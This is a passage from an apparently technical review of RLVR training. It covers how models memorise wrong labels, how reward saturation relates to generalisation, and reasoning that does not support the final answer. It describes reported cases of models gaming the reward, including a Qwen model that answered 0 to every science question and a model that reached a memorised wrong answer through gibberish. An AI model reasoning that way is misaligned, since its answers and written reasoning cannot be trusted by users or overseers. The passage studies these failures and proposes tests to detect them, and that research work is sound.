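The result is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Discarding part of the update every ten steps may make the model's answers less consistent, which would lower the reward for randomly sampled rollouts. The test score would fall less if the test used less random sampling. Memorising puzzles also can't explain a higher training reward if the model met each puzzle only once, since every puzzle was then new to it. Testing both models on puzzles from training and on new ones, with the same sampling settings, could separate these possibilities.

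The discarded components also affected performance beyond the training set. Ye and colleagues found that the simplified models did worse on a safety benchmark. When they instead removed these components only once, after training, most of the models they tested lost some general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. One Qwen model's instruction-following score fell from 78.2 to 74.6.

This experiment can't show where a model would store wrong labels, because a program can check a Countdown solution by arithmetic, without an answer key. Keeping only rank-1 changes probably wouldn't prevent memorisation. Across all the layers of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such changes still contain millions of parameters, many more than a model would need to memorise several hundred wrong labels.

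### How soon the reward saturates

Rahman and colleagues use the speed of learning as a warning sign. They define the *saturation step* as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run, excluding the last 50 steps. They then measure how much a benchmark score rises up to that step and after it. The table shows some results from training on eight questions with correct labels.

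| Training subject and benchmark | Model | Saturation step | Gain by then (points) | Further gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
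| Graph puzzles, Quantum Lock | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models that saturate slowly learn reasoning they can use elsewhere, while those that saturate quickly memorise. Llama saturated first in every subject and usually gained less. Model–subject pairs that saturated quickly with correct labels also tended to tolerate less label noise.

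Some of their own results are exceptions. The general Qwen model saturated in little more than half the time the mathematical one took, but gained more on MATH-500. On Quantum Lock, Llama saturated at step 29 and gained more than Qwen both before and after saturation. On the other graph puzzle, Qwen gained more by saturation, 19.8 points to Llama's 1.8.

The measure is also rather fragile. It depends on the highest reward in the run, so a model whose reward stalls at 0.3 can saturate as early as one that reaches 1. A lucky batch can make the saturation step earlier. Rahman and colleagues also chose questions to suit each model's ability, so Llama and Qwen trained on different sets of eight questions. Their formula for the further gain includes the score at saturation, which should make a negative result impossible. The −1.9 for Llama must therefore come from a slightly different calculation.

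A more basic problem is that the gain on a benchmark depends on how many easy improvements a model has left to make. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often fails to finish a solution or to put its answer in the required form. A model that already finishes its solutions and formats its answers correctly can gain less, even if it learns as much mathematics. An experiment with a single training question shows how large this effect can be.

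### Training on one question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, filled every batch with 128 copies of the same question. With eight rollouts per copy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted it 1,024 times per step, for up to 2,000 steps. They tried many different questions, but studied one in most detail:

The pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. At what speed is the pressure on 4 square feet 32 pounds?

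The first set of figures gives a constant of 1/256. The cube of the unknown speed is then 2,048, so the speed is about 12.7. The stored label was 12.8.

This small label error makes the experiment unusually informative about memorisation. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its samples and 12.8 in 6.3%, so the wrong label, 12.8, rewarded an answer the model gave only occasionally. Within 100 steps, the model earned the reward almost every time.

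Feldman and Zhang's definition requires a comparison with a model trained without the question. This was the only training question, so that model is the untrained one. The memorised part is therefore about 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, assuming the checker did not also accept 12.7. RLVR experiments rarely give this number so directly.

The model became much better at other problems while it memorised a wrong label. The table shows how two measures changed during training: its score on MATH-500 and the share of its solutions that put a final answer in the required box.

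| Step | Answer in a box | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

Training on a single question raised the average score over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.0%, almost the same as training on a set of 1,209 questions that included it (35.9%).

Most of the improvement on MATH-500 came in the first 60 steps, along with the change in format. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer in the right format, the score reached 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded the stored answer. About 80% of the gain therefore did not require a label. The scores were nearly the same when a second language model looked for the right answer anywhere in the solution, so the model being trained wasn't just learning to box answers it already reached. Before training, about 40%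 of its solutions ended in repeated text, and many of these may never have reached an answer.

The share of rollouts that give the stored wrong answer, w, can also rise because the model finishes more of its solutions, and so gives both right and wrong answers more often. Going from 60% to 100% finished solutions could raise w by two-thirds even if the share of finished solutions that give the stored wrong answer stays the same.

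The remaining 7.4 points seem to come from working through the whole problem rather than learning its answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced the wind question with its last step alone, the cube root of 2,048, accuracy on MATH-500 reached only 65.4%.

### Improvement after saturation

Test scores kept improving after the training reward had saturated, which Wang and colleagues call *post-saturation generalization*. For the wind question, the average score across six benchmarks rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. For a geometry question, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half of the total gain.

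This is possible because the training objective included an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for more varied word choices and so produces occasional mistakes. Without mistakes, all the rollouts in a group would be correct and every advantage would be zero. If 0.5% of the rollouts fail, about 4% of the groups will contain at least one failure, or about five of the 128 groups in each step. In a group with seven successes and one failure, the failed rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, which strongly discourages the model from repeating the mistake.

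Wang and colleagues suggest that this lets the model explore new ways of writing solutions, while those that don't work on the question are filtered out. The evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. Performance improved little after about step 150 without the entropy bonus. The bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly added another 0.8.

After about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million rollouts, the model's reasoning on the wind question turned into a mixture of correct calculation and meaningless text in several languages, but still ended in the answer 12.8. The model's solutions to test problems remained readable, and at step 1,860 it scored 74.0% on MATH-500. With the geometry question, the same thing happened after about 1,800 steps.

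Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training question, and the gibberish appears to be specific to that question. The entropy bonus probably contributed. The reward depends only on the final answer, so once the model reliably gives 12.8, it can insert random words to increase the bonus without reducing the reward. When they trained with the entropy bonus alone, the output eventually became random on test problems too, and accuracy fell to zero. In the full run, the reward for ending in 12.8 may have limited the damage.

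### Other labels for the same question

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on the wind question with different labels but the same settings. The last column gives the best MATH-500 score from each run.

| Stored label | Before training | Reward saturates | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 | The most common answer | Yes | 73.4% |
| 12.8 | 6.3% of answers | Yes | 74.8% |
| 4 | An occasional answer | Yes | 57.0% |
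| An arbitrary large number | Practically never given | No | 64.4% |

The model learned to answer 12.7, 12.8 or 4, depending on which was stored as the label. Since only the label differed, this is strong evidence that RLVR can teach a model an active wrong label for a particular question.

The model never earned a reward for the arbitrary number, so only the other parts of the objective could change the model. The entropy bonus alone had raised the MATH-500 score to 63.4% after 20 steps, probably by reducing repetition, and this run scored about the same. One question in the original training set already had a wrong label, which the model almost never produced. When Wang and colleagues trained on that question alone, the score still rose by 18 points.

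The labels 12.8 and 4 had very different effects, although both were wrong and the model learned both. A solution that ends in 12.8 can be right until its last rounding, so the reward mostly strengthens good reasoning. To reach 4, the model has to make a larger mistake or ignore part of the calculation. Training on 4 led to a score 7.4 points lower than training on the arbitrary number, which never earned the model a reward.

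These are single runs, and reporting the best checkpoint hides any later decline. Still, the difference between 57.0% and about 74% is large, and the reward curves would not have shown it because they saturated for all three learnable labels.

A few wrong labels have less effect in a larger training set. Wang and colleagues changed answers in the set of 1,209 questions by adding or subtracting small numbers or switching signs. With 60% of the labels wrong, the six-benchmark average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2%, lower than after training on the wind question alone, even though about 120 correct labels remained. Rewarding format alone gave 28.7%, so the run with 90% wrong labels lost most of the improvement that correct labels could add to that score.

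### What fast saturation means

The one-question runs seem to contradict Rahman and colleagues' claim that fast saturation is a sign of memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated within 100 steps in these runs and gained about 38 points on MATH-500. When Rahman and colleagues trained the same model on eight questions, it saturated after 302 steps and gained about 30 points. One fairly easy question takes less time to learn than eight of mixed difficulty, so saturation speed depends on the questions as well as the model.

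The difference after saturation is easier to explain, because Rahman and colleagues used no entropy bonus and stopped after 496 steps. Wang and colleagues also saw little improvement after saturation under those conditions.

A model can also memorise the training questions and improve on others at the same time, as the model that learned to give 12.8 did. A high reward with a flat test score shows that the model is no longer learning anything useful for the test, but it could have memorised just as much in a run where the test score rises.

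The results for Llama support this reading. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the wind question, its MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8%, compared with 43.2% after training on all 1,209 questions. The larger set should have helped if memorising a small training set were the main reason for Llama's small gains. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama needed at least 512 questions to improve much, so the amount of data may matter in some settings. But Llama also tended to become unstable in Wang and colleagues' runs, and its scores usually declined before step 200.

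Test scores can also stop improving before training reward saturates. With the 1,209 questions, Qwen's test scores had stopped improving by about step 1,000, but its training reward had still not saturated after 2,000 steps.

Rahman and colleagues recommend stopping training when the reward has levelled off and test scores are flat. This is a sensible way to save compute, as long as the training objective doesn't include something like an entropy bonus that keeps useful changes going. How quickly the reward levels off is much less useful as a test for memorised noise.

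### Four patterns and where they overlap

The table shows the expected curves in four simple cases. The row for random rewards follows from their definition, because a reward set by a coin toss has the same average whatever the model answers.

| Case | Training reward | True accuracy on mislabelled questions | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Rises, possibly to 1 | No such questions | Rises, then levels off, sometimes while reward still rises |
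| Inactive wrong labels | Rises, but not above 1 − ρ | Rises with help from other questions | Rises, perhaps more slowly |
| Memorised active labels | Rises, and can pass 1 − ρ | Often rises, then stalls or falls | Rises, then may level off or fall |
| Random reward | Stays at the coin's average | No fixed labels | Drifts up or down, or stays flat |

Only a reward above 1 − ρ rules out the possibility that all the wrong labels are inactive. Below that level, the same reward curve can result from inactive labels, partly memorised labels, or a clean dataset in which some questions are too hard.

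At low noise rates, memorisation of wrong labels is easy to confuse with overtraining on correct ones, because in both cases training reward rises slowly while validation accuracy stays flat. Accuracy on the mislabelled questions, measured against the correct answers, helps to distinguish the two, but a developer who had those answers would already have corrected the labels.

Random rewards are the easiest case to recognise from the training reward, because it stays flat. The validation curve does not identify them, since it can rise, as it does with correct labels, or fall, as it does with harmful ones.

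The curves also don't show whether a model has memorised individual labels or learned a false rule. If the wrong training labels came from omitting the middle divisor of square numbers, a model could learn to make the same mistake and push its reward above 1 − ρ without memorising any single question. Its validation accuracy on questions about square numbers would normally fall, but its score on them would rise if the validation key contained the same mistake.

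## Reasoning that does not support the answer

A model's written solutions might show how it arrives at a wrong label, which training curves can't. In the divisor example, the model can leave out 6, which pairs with itself, so that its reasoning does lead to the stored 8. It can also count all nine divisors correctly and then write 8 anyway.

The model can also use the faulty counting method on other square numbers. A correct count followed by the wrong answer, 8, gives it no way to choose the wrong answer to another question, so it looks more like memorisation. The exception is a model that ends every solution with the same answer. Rahman and colleagues saw this in a Qwen model that they trained by majority vote on science questions. In one solution the model correctly calculated that a mixture needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and in another it derived the right formula for the top speed of a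 wheel. Both solutions gave 0 as the final answer and earned the full reward, because all the other rollouts ended in 0 too.

### One score for every token

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. So if a solution correctly counts nine divisors but then answers 8, rewarding it makes both the count and the contradictory answer more likely.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this equal division bypasses *credit assignment*, working out which steps earned the reward, and makes reinforcement learning much like supervised training on the model's own filtered answers. This is a fair description of a single rollout but too strong across many. If a step is equally common in rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, the updates that make it more and less likely cancel, so only steps that are more common in rewarded rollouts become more likely. GRPO does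 assign credit, but by correlation with the reward, so a useless or false step can also become more likely if it often comes before the rewarded answer.

### When GRPO favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem about this correlation. They divide solutions into those with sound reasoning, meaning accurate and complete, and those with flawed reasoning. Let s be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. Let u be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the rewarded answer, and v the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is then su + (1 − s)v. Subtracting this from u and from v, and dividing by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, gives the average advantages in a large group:

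Sound reasoning: (1 − s)(u − v)/σ

Flawed reasoning: −s(u − v)/σ

If u is greater than v, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one. GRPO then makes sound reasoning more common, even though the verifier does not check it. Wen and colleagues expect u to exceed v because pretraining gives models a strong prior over which conclusions follow from which steps. They acknowledge that u may not exceed v when a bias from pretraining happens to produce correct answers.

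### How a wrong label reverses the inequality

A wrong label makes the assumption fail on its own question. Wen and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from their proof in four steps:

1. The verifier now rewards the stored wrong label, so u and v become the chances of ending in that label.
2. Sound reasoning leads to the correct answer, which differs from the label. Apart from slips in writing down the answer, u is therefore zero.
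3. If the label is active, some flawed solutions end in it, so v is above zero.
4. The difference u − v is now negative, and both advantages change sign.

The table applies the formulas to the eight rollouts from the divisor example, treating the five that end in 9 as sound.

| Stored label | u | v | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | 1 | 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
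| 8 (active) | 0 | 2/3 | −0.58 | +0.96 |
| 98 (inactive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the stored answer is 8, training on this question makes flawed reasoning more common. Training on other questions with correct labels still favours sound reasoning and may outweigh this effect.

Classing solutions only as sound or flawed is also rather coarse, because a solution with one rounding error, like those that end in 12.8 on the wind question, counts the same as one that goes wrong from the start.

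### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Even with correct labels, sound reasoning can become more common overall without becoming more common among right answers. The theorem does not rule this out, because it compares averages over all sound and all flawed solutions, and a flawed solution that reaches the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check solutions by three other models. It found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions with right answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct labels, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

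Wen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training, on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of these solutions were still flawed. The two groups used different models and judges, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Ding and colleagues found that many judges are too strict and reject solutions for trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction.

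The improvement Wen and colleagues found also appeared on new problems. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. By ordinary pass@k, which ignores the reasoning, the untrained model caught up. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, and there was none on a benchmark with many physics problems.

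Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, are more cautious about such improvements. They distinguish *coherence*, the absence of detectable errors in the steps, from *validity*, which requires the whole argument to be logically sound. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics and used GPT-4o to check its solutions for errors. On questions that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% of the untrained model's.

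The 0% follows from the scoring, because Samineni and colleagues counted every solution with a wrong answer as incoherent. The questions that both models solved make a fairer comparison, and coherence improved on those too, to as much as 96%. But GPT-4o, which judged coherence, classified only 57.8% of a set of hand-labelled solutions correctly. Half of that set had no errors, so a judge that never reported an error would have scored 50%. The distinction between coherence and validity is sensible, but this experiment did not measure validity and is only weak evidence about coherence.

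A right answer may also not depend on the written reasoning at all. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting a trained Qwen model's reasoning short hardly changed its answers on some of the 40 kinds of puzzle tested. This is probably because models can solve many of these puzzles without writing any reasoning, so an answer that doesn't depend on the written reasoning isn't necessarily memorised.

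### Penalties for flawed reasoning

One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. In a small test on 45 questions, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that reasoning was valid most often, in 60% of solutions, when 90% of the reward depended on the steps and 10% on the answer. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge model to find flawed solutions with right answers. Their method gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution with the right answer, 0 for a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. Training with these rewards improved scores on AIME and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

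But it would not protect a model from a wrong label. Every solution that matches the stored 8 is flawed, so a perfect judge would give it 0, and all the others would get −1. After GRPO's normalisation, rewards of 0 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so the model would learn the wrong label as fast as before.

In an earlier trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed solutions −1, the same as wrong answers. That would work because all eight rollouts would receive −1 and the model would learn nothing from the question, but it requires a very reliable judge. If the judge missed the flaw in one of the two solutions that end in 8, only that solution would be rewarded, with an advantage of 2.65. Early progress in the trial was also slower, since a weak model often reaches its first right answers through flawed reasoning.

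### Faithfulness and diversity

Rahman and colleagues suspected that Llama's reasoning would explain why its training reward saturated so quickly while its test scores improved little. They studied runs on eight questions with correct labels. At selected steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and OpenAI's o3 sorted them into three groups. A solution was *aligned* if its reasoning would lead to its final answer, and *partially aligned* if its reasoning led towards the answer but had major gaps. It was *misaligned* if the answer contradicted the reasoning or looked like a guess.

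In mathematics, a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's had aligned reasoning. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorised many of its answers. This is plausible for a model that trained on the same eight questions hundreds of times, but reasoning would also look unfaithful if a model solved the problem and skipped steps when writing it up. The evidence that the judge, o3, is reliable is also limited. Two other model judges agreed with it fairly well, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) at 0.75 and 0.65. But Rahman and colleagues tested this only on a Qwen model's solutions, and their conclusion depends mostly on Llama's.

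A bigger problem for label noise is that the judge considers only whether the reasoning leads to the answer, so a solution that forgets the middle divisor and ends in 8 counts as aligned. A model that learned the wrong label through this faulty count would look perfectly faithful. Low faithfulness can reveal a wrong answer attached to unrelated reasoning, but the model may still have learned wrong labels when faithfulness is high.

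Rahman and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that Llama saturates early because it explores too few approaches. They used GPT-4o to group the 16 solutions to each question by strategy, then scored diversity by how the solutions were spread over the groups. Llama's solutions to the training questions were more diverse than Qwen's, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Part of the confusion comes from the score, which measures how evenly a model uses its strategies, not how many it has. The score is (e^H − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of strategies and H is the entropy of their shares. A model that splits its solutions equally between two strategies gets the maximum score of 1, while a model that uses five strategies, one of them 12 times and the others once each, gets 0.37.

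When Rahman and colleagues computed diversity over aligned solutions only, Llama's advantage in mathematics disappeared. In science, nearly all of every model's solutions were aligned, but the mathematical Qwen model's aligned solutions were the most diverse. In graph puzzles, Qwen and Llama had similar shares of aligned solutions, but Qwen's were more diverse. Rahman and colleagues say this combined measure predicts which model will generalise.

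"Predicts" is too strong a word for a measure the paper tested on two or three models in each of three subjects, after the two simpler measures had failed. The word also doesn't fit one of the paper's results, since Llama gained more than Qwen on the graph puzzle Quantum Lock.

### Preparing Llama before reinforcement learning

A correlation between faithfulness and generalisation could have many causes, so Rahman and colleagues tried to change faithfulness directly. They gave one copy of the base Llama-3.2-3B model extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another copy as it was. They then trained two versions of each copy to imitate solutions to 43,500 mathematics questions, one with long reasoning traces in the solutions and one without. Finally, they ran GRPO on each of the four models under the three kinds of weak supervision: eight questions, majority votes,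 and 70% wrong labels.

With eight questions or majority votes, only the models trained on reasoning traces improved substantially, and extra pretraining increased the gains. The results differed with 70% wrong labels.

| Extra pretraining | Reasoning traces | Test scores with 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No meaningful gain |
| No | Yes | No meaningful gain |
| Yes | No | Modest gain |
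| Yes | Yes | Largest gain |

Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model did not improve either. Training on traces raised the share of aligned solutions, and the model that received both treatments was the most faithful.

Rahman and colleagues take this as support for the view that faithfulness leads to generalisation. The experiment is much better evidence than the earlier correlation, because they made the change before reinforcement learning began and used the same questions for both kinds of supervised training. But under label noise, reasoning traces alone did not help, while extra pretraining alone helped a little. Their summary that traces are necessary under weak supervision therefore doesn't quite hold for wrong labels. If faithfulness were the main protection against noise, the model with traces alone should have improved.

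The treatments also changed much more than faithfulness. Extra pretraining improves a model's mathematics, which makes it more likely to start out assigning a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong label. Yang and colleagues' theorem allows recovery under that condition. The reasoning traces contained about four times as much text as the shorter solutions and taught the model to write at length. The shorter solutions also contained reasoning, since the example that Rahman and colleagues print has a five-step derivation. Their experiment compared long exploratory reasoning with short worked solutions, and did not test training without any reasoning.

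Faithfulness may well contribute to generalisation, but the experiment shows only that the two rose together. To test for a causal effect, an experiment would have to vary whether the reasoning supports the answer while keeping its length, style and subject the same.

### Reasoning taken from another maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, a model wrote a record of the search by A*, a standard algorithm, listing the squares examined and their distances. A program can check every step of such a record, so no language model has to judge it. In one version of the training data, they swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path but had the search record from another maze.

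They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using search records in ordinary English. The table shows how often each model found a valid path in new mazes, both of the kind it had trained on and of another kind.

| Training text | Small model, same kind | Small model, other kind | Qwen3-8B, same kind | Qwen3-8B, other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
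| Correct record and path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped record and path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Small models trained on swapped records, which described the wrong maze, did about as well as those trained on correct records and much better than those trained without records. On a third, cave-like kind of maze, the model trained on swapped records solved 11.7% and the one trained on correct records solved none.

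Reinforcement learning can make answers more accurate while making valid records less common. Valmeekam and colleagues used GRPO with correct rewards on a model trained on correct records of cave-like mazes. Its accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This fall was not only due to additional correct paths with invalid records, because correct paths with valid records also fell from about 46% to 39% of all answers. Wen and colleagues' theorem would predict an increase in valid records if they led to correct paths more often than invalid ones did, which was apparently not the case in this model.

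These results weaken the inference from unfaithful reasoning to memorisation. The model trained on swapped records solved 83.3% of mazes it had never seen, so it can't have memorised the answers, yet none of its written searches was valid. Llama's unfaithful solutions are therefore not enough to show that it memorised.

It is less clear how far this applies to the pretrained models that developers use in RLVR. The Qwen3-8B results look quite different from the others, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. Correct records did better than swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, by 22.7 points on the kind in the last column. Swapped records beat training on paths alone on only one kind, by half a point. A pretrained model already understands English, so text about the wrong maze may mislead it in a way that couldn't happen to a model that began training without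 knowing what the words meant.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite question-answering experiments with pretrained Llama and Qwen models, in which supervised training on incorrect reasoning with correct answers gave better results than training on correct reasoning. They suggest that intermediate text can work like an addition to the prompt, making the right answer more likely without explaining it to a reader. They argue that a good answer doesn't prove that the text means what it appears to, but they don't claim that such text is always meaningless.

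### Wrong arithmetic before reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues, who used corrupted solutions before GRPO, came closer to how language models are usually trained. The solutions contained six kinds of error, such as a wrong operation or a forgotten step. Some versions had both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer, and others had only one of the two.

After the supervised stage, accuracy had fallen most in models trained on correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, which is the most direct way to train a model to disregard its own reasoning. But after GRPO with correct labels, even the worst of the 360 corrupted versions scored only 1.8 points below the model that had been trained to imitate correct solutions.

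Misra and colleagues reduced the supervised stage to eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 plus 115 equals 26. After GRPO, the model solved 69.3% of new problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% after supervised training on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% without a supervised stage. They conclude that a model learns the form of a solution from supervised training and the reasoning from reinforcement learning.

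It is plausible that form matters, because the scoring program accepted answers only in one exact format. With 32 attempts, the model without a supervised stage reached 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the others, so it could solve most of the problems but did so inconsistently. It is less plausible that false sums work better than true ones. Eight examples with true sums led to only 60.9%, but there is no obvious reason why wrong arithmetic should teach format better, so differences of several points may be chance.

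Misra and colleagues did not check whether the reasoning was sound after GRPO, and every label in that stage was correct. They showed that a model can recover from bad reasoning when the reward favours good reasoning. With 70% wrong labels, the reward would favour flawed reasoning on every question with an active wrong label, and recovery would be much less likely. A useful next experiment would combine Misra and colleagues' false sums with Rahman and colleagues' wrong labels. If a model that had learned only the form of a solution resisted the noise as well as one trained on long, faithful reasoning, faithfulness could not explain the resistance.

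## How to test a training run for memorised noise

Odd training curves and unfaithful reasoning can suggest that a model has memorised wrong labels. Unlike these signs, a planted-label test can distinguish memorisation from a bad general habit. The tester chooses wrong answers for two groups of similar questions, uses them as labels for one group during training, and keeps the other group out of training. The tester then counts how often the trained model gives the chosen wrong answers in each group. Auditing the existing labels beforehand and doing a few control runs make the result easier to interpret.

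### Auditing the labels first

A tester can estimate the noise rate ρ by hand-checking a random sample of training questions. The tester needs this estimate to work out how much reward the correct labels alone could supply. If 10 of 200 questions have errors, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Even if the sample has no errors, the rest of the answer key may have some. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in the last 100 of GPT-5's judgements they checked, but could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 3%.

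The next step is to sample about 16 answers to each training question from the untrained model. The labels to check first are those that differ from the model's most common answer but still appear among the 16, because they may be active wrong labels. Zhang ran a similar audit on programming tasks, and it predicted well where training would reward programs that failed the stricter tests. The rank correlation was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty.

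Memorisation can also be predicted in supervised training. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) used a classifier to predict which passages a model would learn to repeat word for word. Its inputs were measurements taken before fine-tuning, such as how surprising a passage was to the model and how much one training step reduced that surprise. In most cases, the classifier ranked a memorised passage above an unmemorised one at least 90% of the time. The researchers first removed passages that the model could already reproduce. A tester of RLVR can't remove answers the model already gives, because those are the ones it can memorise. The tester must instead subtract the rate at which the model gave them before training.

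Comparing labels with the model's answers misses a wrong label when the model usually makes the same mistake. If most of the model's solutions to the divisor question ended in 8, the stored 8 would look correct. Such labels are the easiest to memorise, and only the random hand-check would find them.

### Planting wrong labels

The test has six steps.

1. Collect a few hundred questions with trusted answers. Sample each many times from the untrained model, with the same settings as in training, and note its most frequent wrong answer. A wrong answer that the model never gives would earn no reward, so the test would find no memorisation however prone the model was to it.
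2. Check that these answers really are wrong, as Zhu and Kang did. The check can be strict, because rejecting a question by mistake only makes the pool smaller.
3. Keep questions on which the wrong answer makes up, say, 5% to 30% of the samples and the right answer also appears. An answer that the model already gives 90% of the time has little room to rise.
4. Pair questions by subject, difficulty and starting rate of the wrong answer. Toss a coin to decide which question in each pair to train on, and store the wrong answer as its label. Leave the other question out of training, but keep its wrong answer on a list.
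5. Add the planted questions to the ordinary training set and train as usual.
6. Sample both groups again and count how often the model gives the wrong answer on the list.

The planted errors may damage the model, so the tester should train a separate copy. The copy can use a smaller training set than the real run, but it should train on each planted question as many times as the real run would, since this number largely determines whether the model is ever rewarded for matching a wrong label. A smaller set also has fewer correctly labelled questions to help the model, so the copy may memorise more than the real run would.

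Here is an invented example. Before training, the model gives the listed wrong answers 10% of the time in both groups. After training, it gives them to 30% of the 100 trained questions and 12% of the 100 held-out ones, a difference of 18 percentage points. With one sampled answer per question, the standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.056

or about 5.6 points. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 7 to 29 points, and the model has almost certainly memorised some of the planted labels.

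Without the held-out half, the tester would attribute the whole rise from 10% to 30% to memorisation, even though the rate also rose by two points on questions the model never trained on. That correction is small, but if the held-out rate had risen to 27%, only 3 points of the rise would be specific to the trained questions, well within the standard error. The model would have become more prone to its usual mistakes on every question. That would be worse for users, and training for fewer epochs might not help much, because the errors would reinforce one another across questions.

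The held-out half also removes a subtler bias. Some wrong answers get onto the list because they happened to come up often in the first sample, and they will come up less often in the next one even if the model hasn't changed. This lowers both groups' rates by about the same amount, so it cancels in the comparison. If the groups still differ by chance at the start, a fresh sample taken just before training allows the tester to subtract the difference:

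effect = (trained after − trained before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

The result estimates the average of Feldman and Zhang's memorisation measure over the planted questions. Their definition requires a run without each question, but because a coin toss decided which questions were held out, those questions are a fair substitute, and one run is enough to estimate the average. A second run with the groups swapped would allow a comparison, for every question, between a model trained on it and one that wasn't.

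Dai and colleagues ran a similar experiment with correct labels. They trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 questions, 64 of them from MATH-500, and held out another 64 MATH-500 questions. The model solved each of these 128 MATH-500 questions in some but not all of 32 attempts. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the 64 trained questions and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the 64 held-out ones. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 15.9 for the final gap. The decline on the held-out questions accounted for more than half of this growth. A before-and-after comparison of only the trained questions would not have shown that decline.

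Counting answers matters because the usual tests for training data rely on text probabilities, which can fail after RLVR. Dai and colleagues used the probability of reference solutions to try to identify which of the same questions a model had trained on. The test scored 0.908 after two epochs of supervised training but 0.494 after RLVR, where 0.5 is guessing. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that behaviour is a better clue than text probabilities, and compares the trained model with a reference model. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) uses the similarity of a model's sampled solutions. These methods can indicate that a model trained on a question, but they don't show whether it memorised a wrong label, because its solutions could converge as easily on a right answer.

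### How precise the test is, and what it misses

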